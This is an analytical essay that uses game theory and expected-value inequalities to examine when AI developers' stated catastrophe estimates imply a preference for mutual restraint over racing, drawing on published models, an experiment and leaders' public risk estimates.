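# When a developer's catastrophe estimate makes mutual restraint preferable to mutual racing

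## The four outcomes and the comparison in question

A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each works hard not to fall behind the others. Several of their leaders think the technology could end in catastrophe, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

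A common explanation for why developers race anyway is that each would hold back if it were sure the others would too, but none can be sure. This explanation assumes that each developer prefers everyone holding back to everyone racing. But a developer can sincerely believe a catastrophe estimate (the single probability of disaster that a person states in public) of 10 to 25 percent and still prefer that everyone race, because the preference also depends on several things the estimate leaves out. Such an estimate therefore doesn't prove the assumption, even though hardly anyone accepts those odds of ruin in ordinary life.

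### Four outcomes, three games

Suppose two developers each choose either to hold back or to race. The four possible outcomes for each developer are that both hold back (mutual restraint), both race (mutual racing), it races alone, or its rival races alone.

The real field has more than two developers, and in some studies the players are states, usually the United States and China. Extra players make trust harder to establish, since a single one that races while the others hold back may spoil the result for everyone. They do not change the two extreme outcomes, in which everyone holds back or everyone races.

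Game theorists classify such situations by how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the tables below, 4 marks the outcome a developer likes best and 1 the outcome it likes least. The rival's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
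|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

In each column, a state does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this table in *Against racing to AGI* to set out the view they oppose, that a state should race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work).

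An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs in one respect: the best outcome for each side is that both hold back.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Here nobody wants to race against a rival that is holding back. Each side still races if it expects the other to, since 2 is better than 1. The older name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains the newer one by saying that a hunter should do whatever he is certain his partner will do, whether that is hunting the stag or chasing hares. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between states over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has this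 form. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, though they add that a mild preference for mutual restraint would be enough.

In a deadlock, each side races whatever the other does and also prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 3 |

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of two superpowers that both prefer arms racing to arms control. Both race without regret, and no treaty can help them because mutual restraint offers no shared gain. Oye points out that an agreement to hold back cannot benefit both sides if even one of them prefers mutual racing.

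The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game both rank mutual restraint above mutual racing, while deadlock reverses that order. Much of the argument about AI races is about whether a developer would rather race alone or join in mutual restraint, which is where the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ. People on either side of that argument can assume that the developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions in a footnote that deadlock can occur when the risk is very low. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) rules deadlock out by assuming that both countries lose something when they accelerate together and nothing when neither does.

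Developers' conduct does not show which of the three games they are in, because each can end with everyone racing. Oye relays advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest. This advice suits AI because we would expect years of racing from developers that want mutual restraint but cannot arrange it, and equally from developers that do not want it.

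The most familiar defence of racing, "If we stop, others will carry on", compares mutual racing with holding back alone, so it also doesn't settle whether mutual restraint would be better. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the player is a state. The United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and so a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, because abstaining seems riskier. The same government could still be very glad if neither country built one, and Katzke and Futerman think it would be.

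### Why a probability cannot rank two outcomes

The numbers in the tables only rank the outcomes by a player's preference. They don't measure how much the player prefers one outcome to another. The ranking is enough to identify the game, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put weight on anything else in their tables. But working out the ranking takes more information, because with advanced AI each outcome is a gamble. Both mutual racing and mutual restraint may end well or terribly. To rank gambles, one needs to know how good or bad the possible results are and how likely each one is.

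The standard tool is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. A bet that wins £100 with probability 0.9 and loses £500 with probability 0.1 has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = £40. On the usual view of rational choice, a person should take the option with the higher expected value, so this bet is better than no bet. If the possible loss were £2,000, the expected value would be −£110, and the person should decline the bet even though the chance of losing is still 10 percent.

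The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) lets us compare a whole game at different levels of risk. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose each round between safe and unsafe development. A player who chose unsafe against a safe rival earned 2.4 units for the round, and the rival earned 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each and two safe players 1 each, so the single round is a deadlock. Unsafe play also moved a company ahead faster, and the company in front at the end took a prize of 100, or 50 each after a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who had played unsafe throughout, the chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

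In the model, the game lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose safe collect 9 + 50 = 59 units each. Two who always choose unsafe collect 18 + 50 = 68 units each if they avoid the setback, so at a 10 percent risk their expected value is 0.9 × 68 = 61.2. The same arithmetic gives the other outcomes for players who never switch between safe and unsafe. The middle row of the table uses a 30 percent risk, which was not part of the experiment.

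| Risk of setback | Race alone | Both race | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | 59 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 47.6 | 59 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 59 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

Mutual restraint becomes preferable to mutual racing when the risk of a setback exceeds about 13 percent. This threshold depends on how much a player loses in a setback, which in this game is all of their earnings, so it would be a mistake to apply it to AI. The threshold would fall to about 7 percent if a setback also brought a fine as large as those earnings, and rise to about 26 percent if it took only half of them. A player who knew the risk was 10 percent but didn't know the penalty could not tell which outcome to prefer.

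The participants' behaviour also supports the warning against inferring preferences from conduct. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent, although at those levels both members of a pair could expect to earn far more if both stayed safe. The rival's choice in the previous round predicted their choices better than the level of risk did. The participants were playing for a few pounds, so the result is weak evidence about companies, but it shows that players can race when mutual restraint would pay them both more.

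Safe play in the experiment carried no risk of a setback, but developers that hold back for a while and then go ahead may still face catastrophe. A developer's catastrophe estimate is therefore not enough to show whether it would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. That also depends on how bad the developer thinks catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be, and on how much of the danger would remain if everyone held back.

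### Three kinds of restraint

How much danger remains depends on what holding back means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

The mildest form of restraint is a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each choose any speed from zero, a full pause, to one, an all-out race. Safety improves at a steady rate between those two speeds, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. In this model, firms that advance exactly in step with safety face no risk, and their profits keep growing. But if they are already ahead, the risk continues until safety catches up, even if they pause.

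A pause of fixed length is a more demanding form of restraint. In March 2023 an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The effect of such a pause depends heavily on its length and on assumptions about what follows it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two rival countries and finds an 80 percent chance of global catastrophe when both race at full speed. A mutual pause spent on safety research lowers this to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months and to 7 percent if it lasts 24. Those figures assume that the first country to arrive ends the danger from the second. If the second country still goes through its own dangerous period, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

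The most demanding kind of restraint is a permanent stop, which few public appeals request outright. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Someone who doubts that scientists will ever agree has to treat this as a permanent stop, while an optimist may see it as a pause of a few years. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses both this statement and the 2023 letter.

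A developer can prefer one of these forms of restraint to racing and reject another. Suppose it values the present course of things at 0, success at 100 and catastrophe at −300, and puts the risk at 20 percent if everyone races. Mutual racing is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. A permanent stop is worth 0, so the developer would rather everyone raced. If a pause would cut the risk to 10 percent, going ahead afterwards would be worth 90 − 30 = 60, and the delay would have to destroy two thirds of that value to make racing equally attractive. A slight slowdown that cut the risk only to 18 percent would be worth 28, and a modest loss from delay could cancel its advantage over racing. So a company head's endorsement of pacing is no evidence that the company would choose a permanent stop over a race, and a company's refusal to stop for good is no evidence that it doesn't want a pause.

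### The inputs

A developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing when its estimate of the catastrophe risk from racing is above a certain threshold. An inequality gives this threshold in terms of five inputs, so a stated estimate of 10 or 25 percent is not enough to tell which outcome a particular developer prefers.

- The racing risk (q) is the developer's probability of catastrophe if all the leading developers race.
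- The restraint risk (r) is its probability of catastrophe if they all hold back for a time and then go ahead.
- The loss-to-gain ratio (k) is how much worse catastrophe is than the present course of things, divided by how much better success is, where success means that advanced AI arrives without catastrophe, whoever builds it.
- The delay factor (d) is the share of the value of going ahead that survives the wait, from 1 if waiting costs nothing to 0 if restraint is permanent.
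- The developer's trust in its own safety work matters because a company that expects to win the race, and to handle the technology better than its rivals would, may act on a lower racing risk than the one it states for the world at large.

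## Writing the preference for restraint as an inequality

To compare mutual racing with mutual restraint, a developer has to value both on one scale. Zero on this scale is the status quo, in which the world continues without the advanced AI the developers are trying to build. Success is a gain of G relative to the status quo, and catastrophe is a loss of L. The loss-to-gain ratio k is L/G.

### Deriving the condition

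If everyone races, catastrophe comes with probability q and success with probability 1 − q. Mutual racing is therefore worth

(1 − q)G − qL.

Dividing by G gives 1 − q − qk, or 1 − q(1 + k). Dividing every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so only the ratio k matters. A developer that values success at 100 and catastrophe at −300 ranks everything the same way as one that values them at 1 and −3.

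If everyone holds back for a time and then goes ahead, the developer faces the same gamble later, with the restraint risk r in place of q. The delay factor d shrinks the whole gamble, so mutual restraint is worth

d × [1 − r(1 + k)].

The developer prefers mutual restraint when this is the larger of the two:

d − d·r(1 + k) > 1 − q(1 + k).

Moving the terms that contain 1 + k to the left gives (q − d·r)(1 + k) > 1 − d. Dividing by 1 + k gives the condition itself:

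q − d·r > (1 − d)/(1 + k).

The left side is the fall in risk from restraint, with the risk under restraint discounted because a catastrophe after the wait would come later. The right side is the loss from waiting, which shrinks as catastrophe gets worse relative to success. A developer's trust in its own safety work has no separate symbol because it is already reflected in the q and r that the developer uses.

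We can check the inequality with the earlier example of a pause that cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent. There k is 3, and racing and restraint are equally attractive when d is 1/3. The left side is then 0.2 − 0.033 and the right side is 0.667/4, which both come to 0.167.

The condition is easier to use when solved for q. The threshold, the racing risk above which the developer prefers restraint, is

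d × r + (1 − d) × 1/(1 + k).

The threshold is a weighted average of the restraint risk r and the break-even risk 1/(1 + k), at which going ahead is worth the same as the present course. As the loss from delay grows, the threshold moves closer to the break-even risk. The table gives the threshold for a restraint risk of 5 percent.

| Delay factor (d) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (waiting is free) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
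| 0.9 | 9.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 0 (permanent stop) | 50% | 25% | 10% |

If a developer's racing risk is 10 percent and it thinks catastrophe is three times as bad as success is good, it accepts a pause that reduces the value of success by a tenth and rejects one that reduces it by half. With success without a pause valued at 1, racing is worth 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. Success after the second pause is worth only 0.5, so the developer would reject that pause even if it removed all the risk.

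The formula assumes that the developers go ahead after the wait. If the restraint risk is still above the break-even risk, going ahead is worse than the present course, and a sensible developer would keep holding back. With k = 99, the break-even risk is 1 percent, so a pause that brought the risk down to 5 percent would have to continue. Restraint is then worth zero, as with a permanent stop, and the threshold is 1/(1 + k).

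### The two limits

If waiting loses no value, d is 1, the right side of the condition is zero, and the condition reduces to q > r. Any fall in risk is then enough, however the developer weighs catastrophe against success. A developer that expected such a pause to cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would want it. A long pause would lose some value, but a short one may lose almost none, in which case a small fall in risk is enough. With k = 3 and a delay that reduces the value by a tenth, a developer with a 10 percent racing risk prefers the pause if it brings the risk below about 8.3 percent.

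If restraint is permanent, nobody ever goes ahead, so d is 0 and the restraint risk drops out. The developer then prefers the stop when q > 1/(1 + k), or equivalently when k is greater than (1 − q)/q, which is the odds against catastrophe. When q is 10 percent, the odds are 9 to 1, so to prefer the stop the developer must think catastrophe is more than 9 times as bad as success is good. At 15 percent the figure is about 5.7, and at 25 percent it is 3.

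With almost no further assumptions, the same 10 percent estimate supports a pause that sacrifices nothing, but it supports a permanent stop only when combined with a strong judgement about values. Most real proposals fall between these limits, and working out where one falls requires separate estimates of r, k and d.

### Preferring restraint is not enough for an assurance game

A developer can satisfy the inequality and still want to race when everyone else holds back. In an assurance game, the developer must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which is a harder condition to meet.

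Consider two developers deciding on a permanent stop, so that mutual restraint is worth 0. Each values winning the race safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and catastrophe at −4. The risk q is the same whether one of them races or both do, and if both race each has an even chance of winning. The four outcomes are then worth:

- 0 if both hold back;
- 0.5(1 − q) − 4q if both race;
- (1 − q) − 4q if the developer races alone;
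- −4q if its rival races alone.

The expected payoff from mutual racing falls below zero when q exceeds 0.5/4.5, or about 11 percent. The developer wins only half the time, so success is worth 0.5 on average, k is 8, and the formula 1/(1 + k) gives the same answer. The expected payoff from racing alone falls below zero only when q exceeds 1/5, or 20 percent.

| Racing risk | Race alone | Both race | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Game |
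|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.40 | Deadlock |
| 15% | 0.25 | −0.175 | 0 | −0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% | −0.25 | −0.625 | 0 | −1.00 | Assurance game |

These three games need different remedies. At 25 percent, two developers need only convince each other that they will hold back. At 15 percent, both can sincerely ask for an agreement but would break it if they thought they could get away with it, so the agreement needs enforcement. At 10 percent, neither developer wants an agreement.

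The values are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If catastrophe were worth −10, the two thresholds would be about 5 and 9 percent, and all three estimates would give an assurance game. At −1, the thresholds would be 33 and 50 percent, and all three would give deadlock.

The gap between the thresholds can also be much wider. In the experimental game of Fernández Domingos and Han, once the risk of a setback exceeds 13 percent, both players do better if both play safe than if both play unsafe. But if each player chooses either always safe or always unsafe, playing safe against a safe rival is the better choice only when the risk exceeds 51.5 percent. Between these two values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

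Reactive strategies make restraint harder to sustain. A player can choose unsafe once and then copy its rival, and against a rival that always plays safe, this wins the race by half a step at almost no risk. A small violation can therefore be tempting even when an all-out race is not. When reactive strategies are allowed, always playing safe is not a stable choice at any of the three risk levels in the experiment.

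### Models in which waiting costs nothing

According to several published models, an AI race is an assurance game or could become one. In most of them, mutual restraint ranks above mutual racing before any estimate of risk is included, and translating their symbols shows where this ranking enters. One way to produce it is to assume that a developer loses nothing by waiting.

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. That country receives A and the other receives B, at either pace. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk. With even odds, each country expects (A + B)/2 if both keep the baseline pace and (A + B)/2 − c if both accelerate, so mutual restraint is better by c, whatever A and B are.

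In the terms of the inequality, d is 1 and c is the extra risk from racing multiplied by what is at stake, (q − r)(G + L). The model takes c to be positive, so mutual restraint is preferable to mutual racing. A country might still gain by accelerating alone. Doing so raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is the slower country's chance. This gives it an advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but adds an expected loss of c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the advantage is 1.6. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, and in an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game, if c is 2.

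A negative c would make mutual acceleration the best outcome for both countries. An appendix dismisses this case as implausible because it would require uncontrolled AI to benefit society. But earlier arrival could be a benefit even if the risk were real. The benefit of getting medicines ten years sooner, for example, would have to be subtracted from c, and the single-round model has no way to include it.

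A longer version of the model includes something similar, since the countries choose a pace each round and collect interim returns on their investment until the technology arrives. If the chance that it fails to arrive in any round is 90 percent, the formulas weight these returns 9 times as heavily as the final payoff. If mutual acceleration gave each country 0.2 more per round than mutual restraint, the countries would prefer restraint only if c exceeded 1.8. This version still leaves out what the countries lose by waiting longer for the technology, because its chance of arriving in any round is the same at either pace.

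The players in Roussel and colleagues' model are also states, and each either races to superintelligence or pauses. The winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it was racing and no chance if it was pausing. Two states that pause still reach superintelligence, and in the model the delay doesn't reduce its value to them. So q is 0.15, r is 0 and d is 1, and the condition q > r holds however bad a catastrophe would be.

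A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. For two equally capable states, a mutual pause is worth 1 − W/2. A mutual race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, is worth 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C. The pause is therefore better by 0.15(1 − W/2 + C), which is positive for every value of C the model allows.

C determines whether a state would race alone. Let W be 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and let σ, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty, be 0.1. If a state races while an equal rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 82 percent. Racing alone is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), while a mutual pause is worth 0.5. The two are equal when C is about 1.6. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each state races against a pausing rival, and the game is a prisoner's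 dilemma. Above 1.6 it is an assurance game, and above about 8.9 each state would pause even if its rival raced. A smaller winner's advantage lowers the 1.6 threshold, to about 0.8 when W is 0.7.

This result could change if delay reduced the value of going ahead. Suppose C is 1 and the present course is worth zero, the same as a safe loss. A mutual race is worth 0.425 − 0.15 = 0.275, and a pause is worth 0.5 × d, where d is the share of the value of going ahead that remains after the pause. If the pause destroyed more than 45 percent of that value, both states would prefer to race, and the game would be a deadlock, which the original payoffs cannot produce.

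*Agreements Have a Clock* reaches a similar result by assumption. In the game it uses to test an agreement between two countries, cooperation lowers both catastrophe risk and development costs and leaves each country's share of strategic control unchanged, so restraint has no downside for either country.

### Models in which winning a race brings little

In other models, restraint means not building the technology at all, so d is 0 and the result depends entirely on the break-even risk. Restraint is preferable in these models because the average outcome of a safe race is hardly better than the present course, or worse.

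Katzke and Futerman assume that a state cares above all about its own survival, and that being at the mercy of a rival is as bad for it as human extinction. They argue that a race could bring war, loss of control, or a concentration of power that ends democracy at home. A state that puts survival first and gives little weight to gains has a very large k, so its break-even risk is close to zero, and any risk they would call non-negligible is enough to make it prefer restraint. This position is consistent, and it is a good reply to people who argue for racing on grounds of national survival. It is less informative about a company that hopes to cure diseases or make a great deal of money.

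The payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing express this ranking but are not derived from a probability of catastrophe. Their size affects how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. The other payoffs in the published table are 2 and 0, which fit an assurance game only if the state that races alone gets the 2. On that reading, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1 in 9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure. A mild preference for restraint therefore still makes an assurance game, but a little suspicion is enough to restart the race.

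*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives a threshold from probabilities, but for a different comparison, between one side building alone and nobody building. It sets the value of nobody building at zero. If winning is worth 1, the loss in a catastrophe is D, and the probability of catastrophe is q, then building alone is worth (1 − q) − qD, which is negative when q is above 1/(1 + D). The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

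This inequality has the same form as the threshold for a permanent stop but uses a different ratio. D is how bad catastrophe is relative to the value of the developer's own victory, while k is how bad it is relative to the value of success by anyone. The post can ignore the difference because it assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. With even odds, a safe race is then worth zero on average, so any risk of catastrophe makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint.

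This is a severe assumption for a company. Its shareholders might lose a fortune if a competitor built safe superintelligence first, but its staff would still live in a world with the new medicines. The next table keeps the value of winning at 1 and the value of catastrophe at −9, and varies only the value of a rival's safe win.

| Value of a rival's safe win | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
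|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | never | below 10% | above 10% |
| −0.5 | below 2.7% | 2.7% to 10% | above 10% |
| 0 | below 5.3% | 5.3% to 10% | above 10% |
| 0.5 | below 7.7% | 7.7% to 10% | above 10% |
| 1 | below 10% | never | above 10% |

The assurance game always begins at a catastrophe estimate of 10 percent, so the post's central result still holds. The assumption matters below 10 percent. If a developer cares little about who wins, the game changes almost directly from deadlock to an assurance game as the developer's estimate rises, with only a narrow range in between that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

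A reader makes the related point in the comments that most of one's values would probably survive a rival's victory. According to the reply, a deadlock zone does appear at very low risk when the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, but the post left it out because it doesn't move the threshold. On these numbers, though, the zone can extend to a risk of just under 10 percent, close to the estimates some company heads give.

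*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last report in a series on AI chips with built-in hardware for verifying or enforcing agreements, uses a different zero point. It gives both losing the race and catastrophe the value 0, and an agreement between two powers the value 1. It assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. At the values least favourable to the agreement (1.5 and 10 percent), the agreement is stable as long as the first side to break it has less than a 74 percent chance of winning.

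With even odds, a race is worth 0.9 × 1.5/2 = 0.675 to each side, well below the 1 that mutual restraint is worth. A race would be better only if winning were worth more than about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would value winning at between 2 and 10. If winning were worth 3, both powers would prefer a race unless the risk of catastrophe were above 33 percent.

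Aarne and Petrie also admit that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines, so a value of 0 for losing is too low. If losing were worth 0.8, a race would be worth 0.9 × (1.5 + 0.8)/2 = 1.035, and the powers would narrowly prefer it to the agreement even with winning still valued at 1.5. They warn that their conclusion is sensitive to the value of winning, but it seems nearly as sensitive to the value of losing.

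### Whether a shared catastrophe cancels out

In all these models, a worse catastrophe pushes the players towards restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is not true once a race is under way. If everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, a player cannot escape it by letting its rival deploy first, so the size of the catastrophe should not affect the decision to deploy.

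In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Suppose deployment costs 10, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a catastrophe costs each state 400, and the state that deploys first wins the whole prize, worth V. Deploying first is worth 0.9V − 40 − 10, and following is worth −40. The expected catastrophe cost of 40 appears in both expressions and cancels, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever 0.9V exceeds 10, or V exceeds about 11. But deploying first has a positive expected value only when V exceeds about 56. Tan calls the range between 11 and 56 the suicide region, where each state deploys for fear of the other even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe cost 800 instead, the lower limit would stay at 11 and the upper limit would rise to 100, so in this model a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

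The algebra is right, but it concerns a state's best response to a rival that is about to deploy. The catastrophe cost cancels because somebody deploys under either option. When the alternative is that nobody deploys, each state gets 0, so the cost of 40 appears on only one side. Tan's upper limit comes from this comparison with zero, which is why it rises with the size of the catastrophe.

Tan also works out when a planner who cared equally about both states would deploy. The planner adds the two states' payoffs and deploys if the total is positive, which here requires V above 100. If the states are identical and equally likely to be first, each expects half of that total from a race. Each state, considering only its own payoff, therefore starts to prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint at the planner's threshold. The payoffs below come from treating Tan's model as a single choice between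 racing and holding back, with the catastrophe cost at 400.

| Prize (V) | Deploy first | Both race | Nobody deploys | Follow | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −23 | −31.5 | 0 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 80 | 22 | −9 | 0 | −40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 120 | 58 | 9 | 0 | −40 | Deadlock |

The suicide region is an assurance game. Both states would hold back if each could be sure the other would too, and a worse catastrophe strengthens their preference for mutual restraint. Tan shows that this preference may not change their conduct while each expects the other to deploy. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice before the race begins. Tan also doubts that voluntary pauses can work, because they don't change the payoffs. But in an assurance game, an agreement can work without changing the payoffs if it changes what each side expects the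 other to do.

Expectations can also shift during a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can respond to what the other has done. Equally capable firms both pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety allows, and race if they are further above it. The prospect of a future race gives them a reason to hold back now. The shared danger affects what each firm does because one firm's restraint influences the other's.

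The cancellation also depends on the risk being the same however many players race, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions of their model that might fail. In the earlier example, two developers value winning at 1 and catastrophe at −4. If a lone racer brings a 15 percent risk and two racers bring 25 percent, a developer whose rival is racing expects −0.6 if it holds back and −0.625 if it races too, so it does slightly better to hold back.

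## Splitting one catastrophe estimate into the risk with and without restraint

The inequality uses two probabilities of catastrophe, the racing risk q and the restraint risk r. People in the industry usually state a single number, which in most cases is an average of q and r, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks restraint is. Recovering q and r from that number takes two more judgements, which speakers rarely give.

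### What the stated numbers refer to

The best-known estimate is Dario Amodei's. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his p(doom), slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 percent. These add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so his bad case probably covers more than extinction. Axios reports no time limit for the estimate and no assumption about how fast developers would go.

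Two years earlier, Amodei gave a lower figure. Fortune (2023) quotes him as expecting things to go well, with a "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that they go wrong. He may have become more pessimistic since then or have been answering a different question. In January 2026 he published an essay warning of civilisation-level damage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a danger "absent smart, speedy intervention". That warning comes closer to describing the racing risk, because it assumes that nobody steps in, but it includes no number.

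Elon Musk's estimate, usually reported as 10 to 20 percent, is equally unspecific. Axios gives the upper figure without a period or any assumption about restraint. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, while judging current models low-risk. His estimate specifies the event and the period but not what developers do in the meantime. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have declined to give a number. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the risk "actually pretty high" and described himself as optimistic, but neither remark provides a number to use in an inequality.

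Surveys of researchers have similar gaps. Roussel and colleagues cite a three-year-old survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. The highest share came from the version that asked about humans failing to control AI, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That share should have been lower than the one for the broader wording, because a failure of control is only one way AI could bring about that outcome. It would be unwise to read much into a difference of a few points between two such numbers.

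The definition of catastrophe matters more when the estimate is high. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave an estimate of 70 percent in a podcast in July 2026. This was the probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, as Hamamoto points out in a column on the interview, but many people took it as the probability of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a takeover by misaligned AI would not necessarily kill everyone. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, a 20 percent estimate of takeover would be a 10 percent estimate of extinction. The inequality can use either event as the catastrophe, as long as the loss-to-gain ratio k refers to the same one.

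An estimate for a fixed period needs a similar adjustment. In the inequality, racing ends in either success or catastrophe, so q assumes that advanced AI arrives. A ten-year estimate also covers the possibility that it does not arrive in that time. If a developer puts that chance at 20 percent, a ten-year catastrophe estimate of 10 percent means a risk of 12.5 percent if advanced AI does arrive.

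### From one number to two

Suppose for simplicity that developers either all race or all hold back for a time. A person who is unsure which will happen should have an overall estimate of

(chance of restraint × r) + (chance of racing × q).

Solving for the racing risk gives

q = (overall estimate − chance of restraint × r) / chance of racing.

Suppose someone puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, the chance of restraint at 20 percent, and the risk of catastrophe with restraint at 10 percent. The risk with racing is then (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 29 percent. The next table gives the racing risk for other beliefs that fit the same overall estimate.

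| Chance of restraint | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 29% | 26% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% | 30% |

If the speaker thinks restraint is very unlikely, the overall estimate is almost the same as the racing risk, but it reveals hardly anything about the restraint risk because worlds with restraint barely count in the average. Some people state which policy response their estimate assumes. The podcaster Liron Shapira, for example, assumes no special policy response, so his estimate is close to the racing risk, q. The restraint risk would still need a separate estimate.

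The usual mistake is to treat the whole estimate as risk that restraint would remove, which means setting q at 25 percent and r at zero. In the example above, restraint removes about 19 points, not 25. The difference can reverse a developer's preference. Suppose a developer thinks catastrophe is as bad as success is good (k = 1), and that a pause would keep only 60 percent of the value of going ahead (d = 0.6). With r at zero, the threshold is 20 percent, so an estimate of 25 percent seems to favour the pause. But if the risk under restraint is 15 percent and restraint has a 20 percent chance of happening, the same estimate implies a racing risk of 27.5 percent. That is below the new threshold of 29 percent, so the developer would prefer that everyone race.

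In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only racing is risky. They base the 15 percent risk of racing on the surveys, but the researchers surveyed were estimating how the future would go, not how it would go if everyone raced. Some of them presumably expected some regulation or caution and still thought disaster was possible.

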